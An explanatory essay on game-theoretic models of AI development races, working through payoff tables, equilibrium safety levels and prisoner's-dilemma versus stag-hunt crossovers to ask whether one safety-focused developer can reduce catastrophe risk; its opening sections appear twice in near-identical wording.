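# Can one safety-focused developer change the outcome of an AI race? Game-theoretic models and their sensitivity to probability inputs

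## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an AI race, developers gain from reaching a powerful AI system before their rivals. Computers and researchers used to speed up progress can't also be used to make the system safe, and an unsafe system could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the developers that lost. Researchers study this situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams can each get ahead by skimping on safety. Later models can be used to study whether one developer that cares more about safety than the rest can make a good outcome more likely, and what it would have to do.

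This is a practical question in late 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the only step Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access. He left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments.

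Asking whether one developer can change the outcome means comparing two worlds that start out the same. In the first, a safety-focused developer (one that gives up more speed for safety than its rivals would in its place) takes some action, and in the second it does not. The effect of the action is the difference between the two worlds in the probability of a good outcome. This effect depends on how rivals respond as well as on the developer's own safety record. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one developer is working alone and its system would cause a catastrophe with probability 10 percent. A more careful developer, with a figure of 4 percent, enters and has an even chance of finishing first. If only the winner's system matters, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent, the average of 4 and 10. But the first developer now has a rival and may cut corners to stay ahead. If its own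 figure rises to 18 percent, the average becomes 11 percent, which is higher than before the safer developer entered.

The actor may be a company, a public project or a state. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and consider a cautious public project that enters alongside them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The kind of actor matters mostly because different actors count different things as losses. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to the rest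 of society.

### What the developer can do

A safety-focused developer can slow down, do more safety work, or join or stay in the race. People often conflate these choices, and in some models they do coincide. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score in the race is its capability minus its level of safety, so adding safety always reduces speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise give each firm limited resources to divide between safety and speed.

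Slowing down and putting more computing power into safety research are separate choices in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), where a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Racing laboratories put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety. A laboratory that slows down cuts its capability share, keeps its safety share at 5 percent, and uses the freed computing power to serve customers. Slowing can still reduce risk, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and the laboratory knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. But the laboratory also spends more months exposed to the danger at each level. Whether the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure depends on how productive safety research is. If the laboratory learned nothing about safety in the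 extra months, slowing down in this model would only add to the danger.

A commitment is a plan that rivals can see and believe. A developer that quietly spends more on safety may build a safer system, but it gives its rivals no reason to behave differently. According to a summary of the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a company that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should cause its competitors to slow down too.

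One argument for joining the race rather than showing restraint is that staying out does not protect a developer from a catastrophe that somebody else causes. Dziuda gives this as a reason why firms might keep racing even when they expect building the system to do them more harm than good. Since they face the danger either way, they may as well try to win. A safety-focused developer can also argue that its own victory would be less dangerous than a rival's. But one more competitor puts pressure on all the others, as in the example above.

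### Expected utility and a small game

To say which action is best, one needs a way to weigh uncertain outcomes against each other. The usual method is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this for an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the value, or utility, of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if one chooses A. The small subscript matters a good deal here, since an action that leaves all the probabilities where they were has no effect on the outcome.

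The best choice depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so leaving it is now the better choice. Two people can therefore agree that an AI catastrophe is the worst outcome of a race and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks it much worse than the other does.

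In a race, the probabilities also depend on what rivals do. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple race between two developers, each of which either builds a powerful AI system or pauses.

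## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI race is a competition in which developers gain from building a powerful AI system before their rivals. The computers and researchers that a developer uses to move faster are not available for making its system safe, and an unsafe system could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the developers that lost. Researchers study this situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams can each get ahead by skimping on safety. Later models can be used to study whether one developer that cares more about safety than the rest can make a good outcome more likely, and what it would have to do.

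This is a practical question in late 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access. He left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments.

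Asking whether one safety-focused developer can change the outcome means comparing two worlds that start out the same, except that the developer takes some action in only one of them. A developer is safety-focused if it gives up more speed for safety than its rivals would in its place. The effect of the action is the difference in the probability of a good outcome between the two worlds.

A developer can be safer than its rival and still make a catastrophe more likely by entering the race, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose one developer is working alone on a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful developer, whose system would have a 4 percent chance, then enters and is equally likely to finish first. If only the winner's system matters, the overall risk falls to 7 percent, the average of 4 and 10. But the original developer now has a rival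 and may cut corners to stay ahead. If that raises its system's risk from 10 to 18 percent, the average becomes 11 percent, which is higher than before the newcomer entered.

The actor may be a company, a public project or a state. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and also consider a cautious public project that enters alongside them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries choose between racing and a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The kind of actor matters mostly because different actors count different things as losses. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they point out that restraint would be easier to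 sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to the rest of society.

### What the developer can do

A safety-focused developer can slow down, commit to more safety work, or join or stay in the race. In some models, slowing down and doing more safety work are the same thing. Armstrong and colleagues score each team by its capability minus its level of safety, so adding safety always reduces speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise give each firm limited resources to divide between safety and speed.

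In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Racing laboratories put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. A laboratory that slows down cuts its capability share, keeps its safety share at 5 percent, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slowing down can still reduce risk because safety knowledge builds up each month, so the laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. However, it also spends more months at each level, exposed to that level's dangers. If the laboratory learned nothing about safety in those extra months, slowing down in this model would only increase the danger.

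A commitment differs from a plan in that rivals can see it and believe it. A developer that quietly spends more on safety may build a safer system, but it gives its rivals no reason to behave differently. A summary of the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), reports that when one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well.

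One argument for joining the race is that a developer that stays out is still exposed to a catastrophe that another developer causes. In the Harris School of Public Policy summary, Dziuda gives this as the reason firms might keep racing even when the expected value of success has turned negative: they face the danger either way, so they may as well try to win. A safety-focused developer can add that its own victory would be less dangerous than a rival's. But its entry also puts more pressure on all the other competitors.

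### Expected utility and a small game

Choosing among these actions requires some way to weigh uncertain outcomes against each other. The usual one is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this for an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the value, or utility, of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if one chooses A. The subscript carries the whole question about the safety-focused developer: how far do the probabilities change when it acts?

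The best choice depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes rank the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Similarly, two people can agree that an AI catastrophe is the worst outcome of a race and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks it much worse than the other does.

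In a race the probabilities also depend on what rivals do. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple version with two developers, each of which either builds a powerful AI system or pauses. Some made-up values will do to fill it in. If a developer builds the system safely, it gets 10 and its rival gets −10. A catastrophe gives both of them −50. If neither builds, both get 0. Whoever builds first causes a catastrophe with probability 10 percent, and when both build, each has an even chance of being first. The expected utilities are then:

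- building while the other pauses: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4
- pausing while the other builds: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−50) = −14
- building while the other builds: 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−50) = −5

In the table, A's expected utility comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, −14 | −5, −5 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Building is A's best response whether B pauses (A gets 4 rather than 0) or builds (−5 rather than −14), and the same holds for B. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The only equilibrium here is for both developers to build, although both would prefer the outcome where both pause.

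Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. The LessWrong essay disputes the label, arguing that a high enough probability of catastrophe changes the best responses.

The catastrophe probability is the chance that the race ends in a disaster, such as loss of control over AI, that harms every party. In the table it is zero if both developers pause and 10 percent in every other cell. So if only A pauses, its expected utility drops from −5 to −14 and the world is no safer, because B still builds the same risky system.

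That bleak result depends on the table's assumption that only the first system to arrive can cause a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same, setting the probability of disaster at 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level on a scale from 0 to 1. One developer can then affect the risk only by changing who wins or how careful the winner is. In Gan's model, every laboratory instead adds to a shared hazard, a monthly rate of catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. A laboratory that slows down can then reduce the danger no matter who finishes first.

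### Direct effects and response effects

An action's direct effect on risk is the change it causes while rivals' choices stay fixed. Its response effect is the further change that comes from rivals adjusting to it. In the example of the careful newcomer, the direct effect lowered risk by 3 percentage points, from 10% to 7%, and the response effect raised it by 4, from 7% to 11%.

The distinction comes from the economics of competition between firms, where the response effect is usually called the strategic effect. Corvinak's *The role of commitment in business decisions* (2022) gives the example of a firm that earns 15 and can pay 9 for advertising. If its rival keeps its price low, the advertiser earns 17 minus 9, or 8, so the direct effect is a loss of 7. But the campaign makes a high price the advertiser's better choice, and the rival then does best to charge a high price too. The advertiser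 then earns 27 minus 9, or 18. The rival's response adds 10, which turns the loss of 7 into a gain of 3.

In Gan's example of an AI race, three laboratories each put half their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. One laboratory then cuts its research almost to nothing, the level that would be best for all three if they acted together. Its rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan does not divide this fall of 18 percentage points into direct and response effects, but the formula for the shared hazard gives a probability of about 61 percent if the rivals stay at 50 percent. The direct effect is therefore roughly 14 points and the response effect roughly 4.

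Rivals may not respond so helpfully. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the commercial prize for winning is large enough compared with what each laboratory earns regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller. This fits the general theory in lecture notes from Princeton University, which follow a 1984 classification by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. The notes show that the strategic effect of a commitment can be positive or negative, depending partly on whether a rival's best response to a more aggressive opponent is to push harder or back off.

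### A small difference between large numbers

The effect of one developer's action is what remains after subtracting one catastrophe probability from another. Both may be large, and nobody knows either of them well. Suppose that the best estimates are 20 percent without the action and 19 percent with it, and that each could be wrong by 5 points in either direction:

20 − 19 = 1 point less risk

(15 to 25) − (14 to 24) = anything from 9 points more risk to 11 points less

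An error of 5 points would be small for a forecast about technology that does not exist yet, but here it is enough to make it unclear whether the action helps or harms.

The second line is too pessimistic if the two estimates share their errors. Someone who is too optimistic about AI in general will probably set both figures too low, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The analyst still has to get right how the action affects the risk, which depends on how much safety the extra months add, how likely each developer is to win, and how rivals respond. Because errors can be shared, analysts who test such estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, which draws the inputs at random many times, also have to decide which inputs should vary together.

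Shared errors do not cancel completely, because the size of an effect usually depends on the starting level of risk. When Gan reran the model with a catastrophe probability of 25 percent for the race instead of 75, the benefit of a common rule, a limit on research that binds all three laboratories, shrank from 69 points to 21. By the formula for the shared hazard, the direct effect of one laboratory adopting that limit alone shrinks from about 14 points to between 6 and 7. Both starting figures are judgments rather than measurements. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25 percent is the probability that another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

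## How competition sets the level of safety

In the example of the careful newcomer, the rise in the original developer's risk from 10 to 18 percent was an assumption. A game-theoretic model has to derive such a rise from what the developers want and what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues do this with only a few quantities.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which measures how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random, and every value between 0 and a maximum μ is equally likely. Each team picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

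A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, gives two reasons why enmity might be low: being first may bring only a small advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the losing firms care about.

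The maximum μ determines how much a team can gain by reducing safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by choosing a safety level just over 0.1 lower. If μ is 5, capability usually decides the race, and reducing safety rarely changes the winner.

### When no team knows who is ahead

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all the teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

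To find that s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay put.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average, and losing to an equally safe rival gives it s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The total gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The total cost is ε/n.

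In equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent.

The number of teams affects only the expected harm from a team lowering its safety level. Lowering it by ε raises the team's chance of winning by the same ε/μ whether it has one rival or four. But a team with four rivals will probably lose, and its carelessness does damage only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful.

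Lower enmity reduces risk by making a win worth less. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 percent. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Mergers would also reduce n, the number of teams.

### When teams know their capabilities

If each team knows its own capability c but not its rivals', its equilibrium safety level is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability. The weakest teams therefore choose the lowest safety levels, and the race is most dangerous when every team is weak, because the winner will then have a low safety level.

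If all capabilities are public, the level of safety depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3 and the risk is 70 percent.

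The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Such a team has to pick one safety level for all the positions it might be in, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety further. The last two columns show that μ and e determine whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge.

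Private knowledge can also make extra teams lower the risk instead of raising it. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, since five teams are less likely to all be weak.

### When one team commits to full safety

Armstrong and colleagues treat every team alike and have them all choose at once, so their paper has no safety-focused team. But their rules are enough to work out what such a team could achieve. The numbers that follow come from extending their model, not from their paper.

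Suppose two teams, A and B, race with μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, and A publicly commits to s = 1 before B chooses. If B stays at 0.5, A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. B wins the other seven times, and half of those wins end in disaster, so the risk is 7/8 × 0.5, or 43.75 percent, down from 50 percent before A's commitment.

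But 0.5 is no longer B's best response. If B chooses safety level b, A wins with probability b²/2, and B's expected payoff is b(1 − b²/2). The payoff is highest when b is √(2/3), or about 0.816. B then wins two-thirds of races, and the risk falls to about 12 percent.

| | A's safety | B's safety | A wins | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody commits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
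| A commits, B does not know | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 43.75% | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| A commits, B gives it even odds | 1 | 0.71 | 25% | 22% | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| A commits, B believes it | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The direct effect of A's commitment is about 6 percentage points, and the response effect is more than 31. The direct effect is small because A's safety only matters when A wins, and a team that refuses to cut corners seldom beats a team that cuts them. The response effect is larger because it makes B's wins safer, and B wins most of the time.

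B becomes more careful purely out of self-interest, since at e = 1 it gets nothing from A's success. With A at full safety, B has less to gain from cutting corners, because lowering its safety by one point now raises its chance of winning by half a point instead of a full point. B also has more to lose, since it now wins seven times in eight even at a safety level of 0.5. It still stops short of full safety, just as the rivals in Gan's example slow down only partly.

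If B does not see the commitment or does not believe it, A halves its own payoff and lowers the risk by only 6 points. In the third row of the table, B thinks A is equally likely to choose 1 or 0.5. B then raises its safety to 0.71, which leaves A's payoff almost exactly where it started. So A loses by making the promise unless B thinks it has at least about a 50% chance of being true.

B has good reason for doubt, because once B has moved to 0.816, A could secretly drop to about 0.70 and raise its own payoff from 0.33 to 0.43. Each team chooses only once in this model, so nothing happens to a team that breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that choose their speeds continuously, and show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. They find that this restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build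 a larger lead before its rival reacts. So secrecy, which helps in the one-shot model, hurts once firms can respond to each other over time.

A also does better with a strong promise than a moderate one. If A commits to 0.75, B chooses about 0.65, the risk falls only to 31 percent, and A's payoff is 0.31.

These results depend heavily on there being only two teams. If one of three teams commits to full safety, the risk falls from 67 to 50 percent, and if one of five does, it falls from 80 to 75 percent. The lower figures are almost exactly the risks of races with two and four teams, so committing has about the same effect as leaving the race, because the remaining teams still compete with each other. The committed team's payoff also falls, from 0.11 to 0.04 when there are three teams and to almost zero when there are five. In these races, a team that cared only about its own payoff would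 refuse to commit, although a safety-focused team might still do so.

When capabilities are public, the effect of a safety commitment depends on which team makes it. Suppose that A leads B by 0.7, again with e = 1. Without a commitment, A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the risk is 30 percent. If A commits to full safety, B can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk rises to about 70 percent. If B commits instead, it gives up nothing, since it would have lost anyway. A can then win at full safety, and the risk falls to zero.

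### How much a small lead is worth

A leader can lose so suddenly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. They model two states, and state i wins with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

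where k is capability minus safety, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 1, a state whose score is 0.5 lower still wins 38 percent of the time. At m = 6 it wins 5 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit the rule becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues use.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If states know nothing about capabilities, or know only their own, risk always rises with decisiveness, m, unless it is zero to begin with. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that luck decides almost entirely. In a less decisive race, a safety-focused developer also gives up less of its chance of winning by being careful, and its own safety level counts more often.

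Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Two states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but both cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. The danger from close races dominates only when a small lead gives a large advantage.

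They then relax the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If both states run dangerous tests along the way, each state's precautions also protect its rival, and each has less reason to take them. In a very decisive race with no information, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, counting the loser's safety as much as the winner's lowers the safety level given by their formula from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent.

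Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb as a historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments expected a bomb soon. The United States then spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which could explain much of this behavior. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

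### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach similar conclusions about competition from a different starting point. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

Suppose the industry's total resources are fixed. Splitting them among more firms leads the firms to spend a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

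This leads to a critical market size. The expected payoff for the firm that achieves AGI is positive when there are fewer firms than this and negative when there are more, but firms race even when it is negative. Made-up numbers illustrate Dziuda's point that staying out does not protect a firm. Suppose a firm gains 10 if it wins without a catastrophe, every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, and the winner has a 25 percent chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −5. If nobody else were racing, a firm would do better to stay out and get 0. But if a rival will otherwise win with an equally risky system, staying out has an expected payoff of −12.5, so winning is the smaller loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models the timing of investments, and also finds conditions under which firms race at an expected loss.

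Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy summary, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety alongside its capability work. Limiting computing power or other resources could therefore raise this risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

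When one firm's credible commitment to caution slows its rivals, all the firms can end up better off, as teams A and B do in the calculation above. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find only that firms can *sometimes* benefit from committing. One reason may be that a single team's promise does little to reduce the rivalry among the others, as in the calculation with three and five teams.

Industry-wide rules avoid that problem. Bueno de Mesquita uses this to explain why AI companies might call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A firm that wants to be safer but fears falling behind gains from a rule that also binds its competitors. Such calls are therefore weak evidence about how much a company cares about the public. The model also supports mergers and cautious public entry in some circumstances.

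### Two rivals may be worse than ten

In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), danger can be greatest when exactly two developers compete, so more competitors do not always mean more danger.

In this model, every player ends up with a working technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but they also make a catastrophe more likely. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology in use, so a player that is stricter than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium where players do not randomize, they therefore all choose the same restrictions, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. A safety-focused developer's extra restraint has no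 direct effect on the risk and can help only by changing what the most reckless player does.

The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a slight improvement is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. The harm a catastrophe does to each player stays nearly the same. Under Polborn's formula, two players are the worst case whenever the most reckless one values winning less than it fears the catastrophe.

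Polborn's model and that of Armstrong and colleagues give different results because they differ on when a team's carelessness harms the team itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this happens only if the team wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's endangers itself whether it wins or loses. Which model fits better depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the first system to reach some threshold or from any system that is deployed carelessly. In both models, adding a rival to a lone developer makes things worse.

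Polborn also finds that having no restrictions is always a possible equilibrium, since no player gains by being strict alone. But if the players choose one after another, only the best equilibrium remains. A developer can then benefit from going first where others can see it, even if its own restraint has no direct effect.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

All of these models treat speed as an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a reason to deploy second. In its model, two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or later. Deploying now brings a larger market share, but the system may be unsafe. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and watch what happens to its rival. Because the firms build their systems in similar ways, the systems are likely to share flaws, so each firm can learn about its own product from the other's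 experience.

Competition can then distort the timing in either direction. If the chance that a system is unsafe is fairly low, both firms may deploy early although they would make more money together by waiting. At a higher chance, they may deploy less than would maximize their joint profits, because each hopes the other will do the experiment. When the chance is higher still, no firm deploys early, with or without competition.

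"Too little" early deployment hurts the firms but not necessarily anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is usually best if neither firm deploys early. They also find that a premature race is more likely overall when the firms' systems are similar, even though each firm can then learn more from its rival's experience. Deploying first takes customers from a rival only if both systems prove safe, which is more likely when the systems are similar.

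The argument for waiting applies to failures that people can survive and correct. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and that the system then does no further harm. A developer that waits could learn a good deal from a rival's unreliable medical assistant, but not from a permanent loss of control over AI.

In some cases, each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing out. If each firm expected the other to wait, both would wait. A single developer has unusual influence in these cases because a believable promise to wait would remove its rival's reason to hurry.

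## How the probability of catastrophe changes the game

In the build-or-pause table for developers A and B, a system had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and building was the best response to anything the rival did. At 20 percent, a developer that builds while its rival pauses can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, compared with 0 if it pauses too. A developer that trusts its rival to pause should therefore pause too, but one that expects its rival to build should still build, since it can expect −10 from building and −18 from pausing.

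Somewhere between 10 and 20 percent, then, one developer's pause starts to give the other a reason to pause.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in a game where two players each either cooperate (here, pause) or defect (here, build):

- R, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
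- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects.

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are ordered T > R > P > S, as in the table with the 10 percent risk (4, 0, −5 and −14). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

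In a stag hunt, R > T ≥ P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so the game has two Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. In the simplest version, a hare hunter does equally well whatever the other does, so T = P. Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* also uses the name when a hare hunter does slightly better if the other hunts stag, so T > P. An AI race has this feature, since a developer that builds is better off if its rival pauses.

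The two games differ only in whether T or R is larger. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even if it were certain that the other would cooperate, while a player in a stag hunt defects only if it doubts that the other will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who study a race between states to build superintelligence, call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma" for this reason.

### The crossover

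*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple formula for the point where one game turns into the other. Its game is the one in the earlier table, with letters in place of the numbers: winning safely is worth W, losing to a safe rival costs W, a catastrophe costs each side D, and whoever builds first loses control of its system with probability q. The payoffs are:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
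- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

P contains no W because each side is as likely to win as to lose. P is always greater than S, and T is always greater than P, unless catastrophe is certain. The only comparison that can change is between T and R. Pausing is the best response to a pause when T is less than 0, which means (1 − q)W < qD. Solving for q gives the crossover:

q* = W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, q* is 10 percent. In the earlier table, W was 10 and D was 50, so q* was about 17 percent. With W = 1 and D = 9, the payoffs on either side of the crossover are:

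| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the other pauses (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pause while the other builds (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

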